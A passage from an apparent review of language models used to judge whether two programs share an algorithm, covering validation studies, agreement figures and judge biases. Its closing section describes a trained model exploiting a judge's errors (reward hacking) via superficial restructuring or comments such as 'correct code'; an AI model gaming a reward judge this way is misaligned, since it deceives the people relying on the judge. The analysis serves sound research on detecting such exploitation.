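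Labels made under the strict rules were easier to predict. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict each AtCoder pair's label from the contest program alone, without the official solution. The AUC was 0.597 with the original labels and 0.700 with the strict ones. Only the labels differed. They conclude that undisciplined labelling caused the weaker result. That is a reasonable reading, because random errors make labels harder to predict, but labels also become easier to predict if the labeller relies on something superficial, such as calling short programs "same".

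### Small models measured against large ones

Spangher and colleagues also tried a smaller, unnamed model to reduce the cost of bulk labelling, but they rejected it. Its kappa was only 0.388, presumably against Claude's labels, and it wrongly labelled 61 pairs "different" for every pair it wrongly labelled "same".

In 1,000 pairs with the Codeforces mix, the larger model would label 870 "same" and 130 "different". A kappa of 0.388 with errors in that ratio means that the smaller model would wrongly label about 242 of the "same" pairs "different" and about 4 of the "different" pairs "same". It would report about 368 "different" pairs, nearly three times as many as the larger model. A researcher who used the smaller model to measure algorithmic diversity would therefore find much more of it than one who used the larger model.

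Jangra and Muresan tested Llama-3.1-8B, the model AlgoSim uses, on 700 pairs of C++ programs. They chose 500 pairs at random and took the other 200 from the filter for dissimilar programs, to include more borderline cases. Six large models rated every pair, and their majority rating was the reference. Llama did about as well as the untrained code embedding model CodeXEmbed, which had an AUC of 0.686 and has less than a third as many parameters.

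For a judge that only answers "same" or "different", the AUC is the average of its accuracy on "same" pairs and its accuracy on "different" pairs. If Llama answered that way, as AlgoSim does, an AUC of about 0.69 could come from 69% accuracy on both, from 90% on "same" pairs and 48% on "different" ones, or from the reverse. The average of the two error rates is 31% in each case.

This matters for Lee and colleagues' comparison of humans and models, because a false "different" rate of about 24% could account for the whole human figure on introductory AtCoder problems. An average error of 31% makes such a rate conceivable but doesn't establish it, because Lee and colleagues judged short Python programs rather than C++, and the reference verdicts in this test also came from models.

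The direction of a small model's errors may also depend on the task. The model that Spangher and colleagues rejected made almost only false "different" judgments. When Lee and colleagues inspected AlgoSim by hand, they described the opposite mistake, the false "same" in the password example. So a researcher cannot use an error rate from one of these studies to correct another judge's results.

### Six models measured against one another

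Before building their dataset, Jangra and Muresan asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to rate the same 100 random pairs on their scale from "identical" to "very distinct". Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two judges order the pairs, ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, depending on which two models were compared. Comparing each model with the majority of the other five gave an AUC of about 0.85.

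Jangra and Muresan infer that the models put the pairs in much the same order and differ mainly in where they set the cutoffs between ratings. That is possible, but it is more likely that some of the models also disagree about the order. Suppose two judges put 100 pairs in the same order, but one gives each of the four ratings to 25 pairs, while the other rates 70 pairs "identical" and gives each of the remaining ratings to 10. Their rank correlation is only 0.79 because so many pairs are tied. For it to fall to 0.46 with no disagreement about order, one judge's ratings would have to be much more lopsided, with 90 pairs rated "identical", for example. Publishing how often each model used each rating would help settle the question.

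Part of the gap between the "modest" correlations and the "high" AUC comes from the choice of comparison. The correlations compare one model with another, while the AUC compares a model with a majority, and comparison with a majority makes any judge look better.

An AUC of 0.85 measures how well a judge orders pairs, not how often its verdicts are correct. A judge that rated every "same" pair "distinct" and every "different" pair "very distinct" would order the pairs perfectly and have an AUC of 1. But with the line drawn between "variation" and "distinct", it would call every pair different. If Jangra and Muresan are right that the models disagree about the line, this error is the main concern when a researcher uses the models' ratings as verdicts.

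Six models can agree and still be wrong, because they may share the same errors. Jangra and Muresan also used agreement between models to choose a labeller. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which assigned the paradigm, technique and data structure labels, agreed best with the other five models and was the cheapest. This method selects the most typical model. If the other five all mislabel a trick as "greedy", a model that labels it correctly will get a lower agreement score.

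Jangra and Muresan's one test against human labels is indirect. It tests two embedding models, trained on the verdicts of three judges, on Python pairs that Zhang and Lu made by hand. For CodeXEmbed, training widened the gap in average similarity between pairs with the same steps and pairs of different algorithms from 0.08 to 0.23. For Jina, a much smaller model, training narrowed the gap from 0.14 to 0.09, which they suspect is due to overfitting. CodeXEmbed's improvement suggests that the verdicts carry information about algorithms, since the training programs were in a language other than Python. But the test has only six pairs with the same steps, and Jina's results got worse.

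### A judge and a rule-based classifier

*The Invisible Lottery* classifies more than 46,000 model-written programs by the algorithm they use. It relies mainly on a classifier that parses each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and looks for patterns typical of each algorithm. For tree traversal, for example, the classifier has to distinguish recursion from an explicit stack. The patterns have to be written separately for each of the study's 11 tasks.

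In a check on 100 programs, the classifier's labels were right for 87%, with about 95% for tree traversal and 82% for programs that evaluate arithmetic expressions. Many of the disagreements were between methods with a similar structure, such as dynamic programming from the top down and from the bottom up. The researchers then had GPT-4o label 110 programs and compared the answers with the classifier's:

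| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same label | 80 |
| Both labels correct, but one more specific | 17 |
| Ambiguous program | 8 |
| Genuine disagreement | 5 |

The exact agreement is 73%. Counting the 17 differences in detail as agreement raises it to 88%, the adjusted figure the paper reports. Counting only the 5 genuine disagreements as errors would give 95%.

The 88% figure is suitable for judging whether GPT-4o's label fairly describes a program, but 73% is the better figure when algorithms are counted by their distinct labels, because labels that differ only in detail would inflate the count. The adjustment also requires someone to decide which differences are only matters of detail, which is again a question of granularity.

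The classifier is a useful reference because there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as a language model. It doesn't read comments, and a program's purpose cannot bias its output. But it is wrong on about one program in eight, so when it disagrees with GPT-4o, either may be wrong. The comparison was also meant to check the classifier rather than the judge.

Errors of this size are tolerable for the study's own question. Changing incidental words in the prompt shifted the share of programs using a given algorithm by a median of 40 percentage points. With two possible algorithms and a classifier that mislabels 13% of the programs using each, a true shift of 40 points would be measured as about 30. Random errors would shrink the effect, so they could not account for it. A researcher looking for a 5-point difference between two models would need much more accurate labels.

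### A blind audit in mathematics

A check in mathematics is closer to the ideal design. Spangher and colleagues used a large open model, Qwen3.5-122B, to decide whether a solution posted on a forum takes the same approach as a reference solution. Three blind auditors then examined 50 cases. Agreement was 72%, with a kappa of about 0.44, and rose to 85% on high-confidence cases. In the audit, the judge was also conservative, with no bias towards answering "same".

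A kappa of 0.44 with 72% agreement implies that chance agreement was 50%, so the sample must have been fairly balanced, and a rare label cannot explain the low kappa. The 95% interval for the agreement runs from about 60% to 84%. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' study of approaches in mathematics, the two human annotators agreed on 80% of pairs. The judge may therefore be nearly as good as a person or clearly worse.

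Spangher and colleagues also do not specify whether the auditors were people, and elsewhere in the paper the "blind auditor" is a language model. Even with human auditors, the result would not transfer directly to code, because readers have to work out a program's method without the phrases that usually identify it in a written solution ("by induction", "let x be").

### The checks side by side

The agreement figures in the table are on different scales and cannot be ranked.

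| Study | Task | Reference | Sample | Agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chon and colleagues | Score a pair's similarity from 1 to 5 | Ratings by 15 students | 100 pairs | Correlation 0.77 | Four of the five levels concern editing, not the algorithm |
| Lee and colleagues | Call a pair similar or novel | Eight students who saw the judge's answer | 60 pairs | Acceptance 0.91, 0.78 and 0.72 | Students may have deferred to the explanation |
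| Spangher and colleagues, Codeforces | Decide whether a pair shares its core idea | A second run of the labelling | Part of 2,255 pairs | 91.8% | Measures consistency, not accuracy |
| Spangher and colleagues, smaller model | The same | Presumably Claude Sonnet's labels | Not given | Kappa 0.388 | No human labels |
| Jangra and Muresan, six models | Rate a pair on four levels | Majority of the other five models | 100 pairs | AUC about 0.85 | Shared errors count as agreement |
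| Jangra and Muresan, Llama-3.1-8B | Judge a pair's similarity | Majority of six models | 700 pairs | AUC about 0.69 | The reference may be wrong |
| *The Invisible Lottery* | Name one program's algorithm | Rule-based classifier | 110 programs | 73%, or 88% after adjustment | The classifier makes errors of its own |
| Spangher and colleagues, mathematics | Decide whether two solutions share an approach | Three blind auditors | 50 cases | 72%, kappa 0.44 | Not code, and the auditors may be models |

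## Biases and systematic errors of algorithm judges

The validation studies mostly measure how often a judge agrees with some reference and give little detail on what misleads it. The documented mistakes in same-algorithm verdicts come mainly from a few published examples. Researchers know more about how judges err when deciding whether two programs are functionally equivalent, whether a program is correct, or which of two programs is better. Biases found in those tasks are worth testing for in same-algorithm judges, but their size may differ.

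### Comparing purpose instead of method

In the password example from Lee and colleagues, the judge wrongly labeled two programs as similar because both count combinations. One program computes N³, while the other lists every combination. For N = 9, the first does two multiplications and the second builds a list of 729 passwords.

Lee and colleagues also print the judge's reply for a pair that does share its method, N³ and N × N × N, and it ends almost identically to the wrong reply. The judge describes the second program as having similar logic "but with a more explicit and step-by-step approach" in the correct reply, and "a more explicit and iterative approach" in the wrong one. It seems to have treated listing 729 passwords as a longer way of multiplying.

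All correct solutions to a problem share a purpose, so a judge that compares purposes will call every such pair "same". Lee and colleagues found that the model could explain each program but had trouble identifying which aspect to compare. They expect better reasoning to solve this. One example cannot show how common the mistake is, and a sample of solutions to a single problem cannot separate purpose from method, because the purpose never varies. A better test varies both:

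| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Two running totals | A running total and the formula n(n+1)/2 |
| Different problems | Breadth-first search in a maze and in a sliding puzzle | Breadth-first search in a maze and the formula n(n+1)/2 |

A judge that compares purposes will fail in the top right and bottom left cells. One that compares methods will get all four right.

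One possible remedy is to have the model describe how each program reaches its answer, without naming the task, and then compare only the descriptions. Leaving out the problem statement may also help, though the code often reveals the task, and the judge sometimes needs the statement to tell whether a difference matters. Both remedies draw attention to details of the code, which can lead the judge to label two implementations of the same algorithm as different.

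### Mistaking the packaging for the algorithm

Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways. They can move a few lines into a helper function, replace a `for` loop with a `while` loop, or call a library instead of writing the loop. A judge that treats these as differences in algorithm wrongly labels the programs "different".

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, both programs use breadth-first search to find the fewest moves that turn a number into 1, where a move either doubles the number or divides it by 6. The second program has a helper function that lists the next numbers. The judge's reply described this as "a different approach to perform the operations" but still concluded that the programs were similar.

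The reply also omitted the one real difference in method. The first program stops when it reaches a number not divisible by 3, since no sequence of moves from there can reach 1. The second has no such rule, so given the number 2, it keeps doubling until it passes a billion, while the first stops at once. Whether this makes them different algorithms depends on how finely algorithms are distinguished, but it is a better reason to call them different than the helper function is.

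Other papers contain clearer cases of judges labeling programs as different when they use the same algorithm. *PRISM* gave three different labels to programs that compute the Bell numbers with the same recurrence. Almost all the mistakes made by the small model that Spangher and colleagues rejected were also of this kind.

It is easy to test whether a judge mistakes restructured code for a different algorithm, because a script can generate the test pairs. The script copies a program and moves the body of a loop into a function or changes the type of loop. Under any reasonable definition of "same core idea", the copy uses the original's algorithm, so every "different" verdict is wrong and the pairs need no human labels. However, the test only measures errors on near-copies. Two people's independent implementations of the same algorithm will differ in more ways than a script can imitate.

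Researchers can use the prompt to list harmless differences between programs, as Spangher and colleagues do, or have software rewrite all programs in a uniform style before judging. A list always leaves out some differences, and rewriting handles layout and loops much better than it handles a library call that replaces twenty lines of code.

### Small edits and restructured code

Much of the evidence on surface form concerns functional equivalence. For the benchmark CETBench, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, took Python contest programs and applied up to five small edits, drawn from seven kinds. Each kind has a harmless version, such as renaming a variable everywhere, and a harmful one, such as renaming it in only some places, which breaks the program. They ran the edited programs on tests to confirm the effect, then asked models whether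 the two programs in each pair always give the same output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three OpenAI models, the newest from November 2025.

| Pair | Right answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a program after harmless edits | equivalent | 97.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Two copies after at least one harmful edit | not equivalent | 81.0 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
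| Two correct programs, written differently | equivalent | 72.8 | 70.8 | 53.8 |
| A correct and an incorrect program | not equivalent | 67.2 | 86.9 | 85.2 |

Before the edits, all three models recognised almost every pair of identical programs. After harmless edits, GPT-5.1 wrongly judged nearly one pair in ten to be different. An algorithm judge that made this error would wrongly call programs different when they use the same algorithm under every commonly used definition, except those that require nearly identical text.

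The second row applies differently when the question is about algorithms. A harmful edit, such as mistakenly writing `range(1, n)` in the summing loop, changes the output but often leaves the method intact. A model that is good at spotting such bugs may give more false "different" verdicts unless it is prompted to ignore bugs.

For the third row, Oza and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that models often failed to recognise that two different algorithms solve the same problem. Some correct answers also rested on this mistake, because the model missed the harmful edit and wrongly attributed a difference in output to the difference in algorithm. This is an error when judging functional equivalence, but it is mildly encouraging for an algorithm judge because it means the models notice differences in method.

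*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if two programs are functionally equivalent, using pairs that it describes as having different algorithms. The best of the 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 84.2% of these pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind AlgoSim, was right on 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures don't measure how well a model judges whether two programs use the same algorithm, because that question can have a different answer. For example, the benchmark's prompts include a worked example that pairs bubble sort with insertion sort and labels them equivalent, though an algorithm judge should call them different. The equivalent pairs were also built from accepted contest submissions without checking that the algorithms differ, so some pairs may well share one.

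Their results on restructured code are more relevant. They used a compiler to reorganise programs for graphics chips, for instance by splitting a matrix calculation into blocks that fit into fast memory. The output stays the same apart from rounding. o3-mini correctly classified only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. Part of the gap arises because the inequivalent pairs perform unrelated calculations and are easy to tell apart. But 27.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have taken the reorganised code as a sign of different behaviour. If an algorithm judge reacts the same way, it will label programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order as different algorithms.

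Newer models may do better on both benchmarks. Researchers can check their own judge by running it on edited copies, with the correct answers adjusted to fit the definition of "same algorithm". Training on such pairs may help. When Oza and colleagues trained small open models on a mix of edited and unedited pairs, accuracy on edited pairs rose from 69.2% to 84.2% for one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They trained and tested on the same seven kinds of edit, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds.

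### Comments, names and unused code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models judge code quality. The researchers took 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and asked models whether each program was correct. They then edited the programs without changing what the programs do.

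Comments had the largest effect. When two or three comments described the wrong task, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the correct Python programs, down from 84.7%. When a comment at the top read "correct code", Llama-3.1-70B accepted 41.9% of the incorrect ones, up from 16.5%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Misleading comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1.

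Changes to the code itself also led Gemini 2.0 Flash to accept more incorrect Python programs. It normally accepted 36.5% of them. Replacing the variable names with strings of 24 random letters raised this to 48.2%, and adding eight functions that the program never calls raised it to 53.4%.

These figures show that a model's verdict may follow a comment rather than the code beneath it. They don't predict how often an algorithm judge errs, or in which direction, because they concern judgments of correctness, and neither "same" nor "different" corresponds to "correct". An algorithm judge could be misled by a comment such as "binary search" above a loop that checks every item. Researchers can test for this by having the model judge each pair with the original comments, with no comments, and with comments that name the wrong algorithm.

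Stripping comments removes the bias they cause, with almost no downside. Names are harder to handle, because good names help the reader and even neutral ones can affect the judgment. In Moon and colleagues' tests, random two-letter names made the model more lenient than the original names did. Because an algorithm judge sees two programs, renaming both in the same way may cancel some of this effect, but that needs to be tested. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging made it somewhat less sensitive to the changes, but lowered its accuracy on the unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

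### Order and authorship

Surface form affects a judge's answer to a symmetric question, such as "same or different?", as much as its answer to any other question. Two well-known biases of quality judges, favoring an answer because of its position in the prompt and favoring the judge's own writing, take a different form when the question is symmetric.

When a language model judges which of two programs is better, a preference for the first program causes errors because "the first is better" is a possible answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tests for this by showing the judge every pair in both orders and checking whether it picks the same program each time. A judge of whether two programs use the same algorithm answers "same" or "different", so a preference for the first program does not favour either answer.

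Order can still matter if the prompt treats the two programs unequally. AlgoSim's prompt, for example, calls one of them the "previous solution". A model given the formula first might treat the loop as the same idea written out at length, but might treat the formula as a new insight if it came second. This example is hypothetical, but Zhao and colleagues found related evidence in quality judging. A note calling one program a refined revision and the other the original draft strongly shifted the verdicts of two small Qwen models, although the code had not changed.

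To measure whether the order of the two programs affects a model's verdict, a researcher can have the model judge each pair in both orders and count the verdicts that change. Some verdicts would change even without a swap, because models vary from run to run, so the researcher also has to repeat the original order. If 12 of 100 verdicts change after a swap and 8 change in a repeat, order accounts for about 4. A prompt that calls the programs A and B and asks about both in the same words should reduce the effect.

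A common safeguard is to run the judge on both orders of each pair and combine the verdicts, but the combining rule can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose a judge wrongly answers "different" for 10% of "same" pairs and "same" for 10% of "different" pairs, and its errors in the two orders are independent. If the researcher accepts "same" only when both orders give it, false "same" verdicts fall to 1%, but false "different" verdicts rise to 19%. Sending split pairs to a person avoids this trade-off but requires more human work.

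A judge deciding whether two programs use the same algorithm does not pick a winner, so a bias toward its own output is more likely to appear as unequal error rates. The judge may be more accurate on code in its own style, or it may label two programs "same" because both resemble its own output. Either would distort a comparison between human-written and model-written programs. Zhao and colleagues tested self-preference by attaching a note that one program came from the judge's own model family. This measures the effect of the note, not whether the model recognises its own code.

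This bias could arise in Jangra and Muresan's study, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was both a judge and one of the 24 models whose diversity they measured. The judges rated only pairs of human-written programs, and an embedding model trained on those ratings measured diversity, so any bias could only have affected the measurements through the embedding model. The link is more direct in a second test, which checks whether models can reproduce particular human solutions. There, Gemini labelled the algorithms in programs by Gemma, another family of Google models. This isn't evidence of bias, but a labeller from another company could check a sample. The more general test is to collect blind human labels for programs from both sources and compare the judge's error rates on each. Rewriting all programs in a uniform style may reduce the problem, unless the rewriting model's own style favours one source.

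### Missing code and missing answers

Jangra and Muresan give the judge at most 4,000 characters of each program. If a program starts with a long pasted block of shortcuts, this limit can cut off the algorithm.

When a prompt cuts off long programs, the remaining text may leave out the algorithm. Two different algorithms behind the same pasted block will then look identical, which favours a false "same", while one algorithm behind two different blocks may get a false "different". Both errors are inferred from how the prompt works and have not been observed. They should be rare for easy problems, which tend to have short solutions. In Moon and colleagues' collection of beginner solutions, the average C++ program had about 1,000 characters and the average Java program about 1,650. A researcher can measure the effect by taking pairs that fit within the limit and adding unused code at the top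 until the algorithm is cut off. If the verdict changes only at that point, the cause is the missing algorithm.

The best remedy is to remove unused code before applying the length limit, and to report how many programs still exceed it. A higher limit also helps, but irrelevant code can sway a judge even when nothing is cut off, as Moon and colleagues found in their test with eight unused functions.

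The model's reply can also get cut off. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of quality judging, a general Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A small Qwen model specialised in code gave one for about 99%. If an algorithm judge answered 44% of pairs, half of them with "same", and the software counted missing verdicts as "different", the software would report 78% of the pairs as "different". Li and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the answer from badly formatted replies and assigned "yes" or "no" at random if that failed. Random answers favour neither verdict, but they add errors of both kinds. Retrying and then reporting the remaining failures separately is safer, though the pairs that fail may be the longest and hardest.

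### Thresholds and model updates

Two judges can be equally good at distinguishing pairs that use the same algorithm from pairs that don't, and still give very different verdicts because one has a higher similarity threshold for answering "same". Jangra and Muresan suspect that differences in this threshold explain most of the disagreement among their six judges.

In the CETBench results on functional equivalence, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 have similar accuracy but differ in how often they answer "not equivalent". Across 2,000 pairs of correct programs and 2,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4o's average accuracy on the two sets is 70.0% and GPT-5.1's is 69.5%. GPT-4o calls 47% of the 4,000 pairs "not equivalent", while GPT-5.1 does so for 66%. A researcher who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 halfway through a study would see the share of "not equivalent" answers rise by 19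 points without any change in the programs.

GPT-5.1's stricter judgments may sometimes be justified. The prompt left out the problem statement, so the model had no information about which inputs the problem permits. Lee and colleagues' two programs that look for a 9 agree on every two-digit number. But for 905, the text search prints "Yes" and the other program prints "No", because it checks only whether the last digit or the number formed by the remaining digits equals 9. A careful reader who had not seen the problem would be right to call the programs inequivalent.

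Changing the prompt can also move the threshold. When Oza and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, it recognised fewer of the broken copies (65.5%, down from 81.0%) but slightly more of the differently written correct programs.

A judge can lean towards "same" or "different" even when the question is symmetric, and averaging over both orders does not remove this bias. To compare two judges, a researcher can run both on the same labelled pairs and measure their false "same" and false "different" rates separately. If the judges give scores, the researcher can then choose a cut-off for each one. Jangra and Muresan did something similar with their embedding model. They took pairs from 150 problems that their judges had already selected as different, and set the cut-off so that only a tenth of the pairs counted as matching. If the judges were right, this limits false "same" verdicts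 on such pairs to about 10%, but it does not limit false "different" verdicts. If a judge answers only yes or no, the researcher has to change the prompt and test again.

The usual precaution against model updates is to use a dated version, such as GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, and to record it. Companies eventually withdraw old versions. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, though they may be weaker judges. If a switch is unavoidable, judging a few hundred old pairs with both versions shows how much the results change, but not which version is right.

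### Why an ensemble may not help

Majority voting cannot remove mistakes that the judges share. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. On 10% of all pairs, something misleads all three, such as the two programs having the same purpose, and the judges' other errors are independent. The table compares these judges with judges whose errors are all independent.

| | All errors independent | Half the errors shared |
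|---|---|---|
| One judge is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the error rate below 10%. Judges with shared errors agree more often than judges that err independently, but their unanimous verdicts are nine times as likely to be wrong. A researcher who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore choose the less accurate ensemble.

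EquiBench documents errors that language models share when judging functional equivalence. On equivalent pairs of GPU programs, OpenAI's o3-mini was right 27.5% of the time, OpenAI's o1-mini 2.5%, and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1 28.0%. A majority vote of the three needs two correct answers per pair, so it could be right on at most 29% of the pairs. Combining these judges from different companies would therefore gain at most one percentage point over the best single judge.

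It is reasonable to suspect that different models make the same errors when judging whether two programs use the same algorithm, since they have learned from much of the same public code. Almeida and colleagues, cited by Jangra and Muresan, studied writing programs rather than judging them. They found that combining programs from different models made software more reliable but did not guarantee that the programs would fail independently.

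Counting how often two judges are wrong about the same pair, as measured against blind human labels, shows whether their errors are independent. If each judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, the second judge adds little. Judges with different prompts, or a judge combined with a method that runs the programs, should share fewer errors than three models reading the same text. They can still share some, and adding a weak judge can cause a good one to be outvoted.

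Agreement among models cannot replace human labels. Models would be expected to agree closely if they were all right, but also if they all compared the programs' purposes instead of their methods. Only a reference from outside the models can distinguish these cases. Human labels are also needed because people choose the definition of "same algorithm". If every model applies a finer definition than the researcher intended, their agreement will not reveal the mismatch.

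### Tired annotators

Some of a model judge's apparent errors on long programs may be human errors. Comparing two 300-line solutions is tedious, and an annotator on the fortieth pair of the day may skim, while fatigue does not affect a model. The students in Lee and colleagues' study agreed less on pairs with large edit distances, which fits this explanation but could also reflect a real difference of opinion about granularity.

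Program length can bias language models used as judges. As Moon and colleagues added unused functions to programs, their judge became steadily more likely to call the programs correct, whether or not they were. A model may therefore make errors even if it processes the last pair of programs as carefully as the first.

Testing the reply requires pairs whose correct answer does not depend on either side's reading. A researcher could start with short programs that experts agree on. A script would make "same" pairs by editing one copy of a program without changing its algorithm, and the researcher would make "different" pairs by replacing one part, such as a mergesort, with an insertion sort. The researcher would then add plausible but unused code to produce versions of each pair at several lengths. Annotators and models would judge the pairs without seeing each other's answers, and each annotator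 would get the lengths in random order.

Showing annotators the pairs in random order separates the effect of program length from that of fatigue. If people do worse on long pairs even at the start of a session, length is the problem. Fatigue is the problem if they do worse late in a session even on short pairs, and shorter sessions would fix it. If the models stay accurate on long pairs while rested annotators become less accurate, that would suggest that length impairs people more than models. This result would apply only to differences that a researcher can plant in the programs. It would not extend to pairs on which experts disagree about what counts as the same algorithm, because careful reading does not produce a right answer for those.

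For real program pairs, a check that takes less work is to give a new expert each disagreement between the judge and the human majority, with a short argument for each answer and no indication of which answer is the judge's. If the expert usually agrees with the judge on long programs and with the human majority on short ones, the original labels for long programs need redoing. The expert may favour the better-written argument, so both should have the same length and style.

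### When the verdict is a reward

A judge's errors become more serious when researchers use it to train a model. Mistakes that are rare in a fixed collection of programs can become common during training, because the model is rewarded for programs the judge accepts as new and can learn to write ones that the judge wrongly labels as new.

With α = 1, the rule by Hu and colleagues divides an attempt's training signal by the size of its group. For example, suppose eight attempts at summing the numbers from 1 to n all use a running total, but one of the correct ones puts the loop in a helper function under the comment "alternative method". If the judge puts that attempt in its own group, it keeps its full signal, while the other correct attempts each keep a seventh of theirs. The model therefore learns to write the helper function more often. Once half of the attempts have it, correct attempts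 in both groups keep a quarter of their signal, and the advantage disappears until the model finds another superficial change that the judge mistakes for a different algorithm. Eventually, the judge may sort the eight attempts into eight groups, even though they all use the same algorithm.

This sequence is only a prediction for code. The nearest documented case is in mathematics, where the model that Lee, Kim and colleagues trained apparently learned to exploit its judge. Moon and colleagues' results suggest that a model could easily exploit a code judge through comments, since a two-word comment made a judge accept many more incorrect programs.

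A validation study done before training cannot rule out that the model will learn to exploit the judge's errors. An error rate of 5% on ordinary programs may not hold during training, because training changes what the model writes. Researchers therefore have to repeat the check during training, on the model's latest output. They can compare how many groups of programs with the same algorithm are found by the training judge and by a second judge that never supplies rewards. If only the training judge's count rises, the model may be exploiting that judge's errors. Blind human labels on a small sample can then show whether the new groups contain new algorithms.

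Removing comments and standardising names before judging prevents the simplest disguises, but the model writing the programs can still vary their structure. Comments and names are less likely to affect fixed rules that detect particular algorithms, like those Zhang, Liu and colleagues use for optimisation programs, but these rules detect only the algorithms they were written for. Running the programs and comparing their intermediate states removes the influence of comments and names altogether, but a model could defeat this too by doing the same work in a different order. A second judge loses its value as a check if researchers use its counts to choose among training runs, because they then select for its mistakes too.
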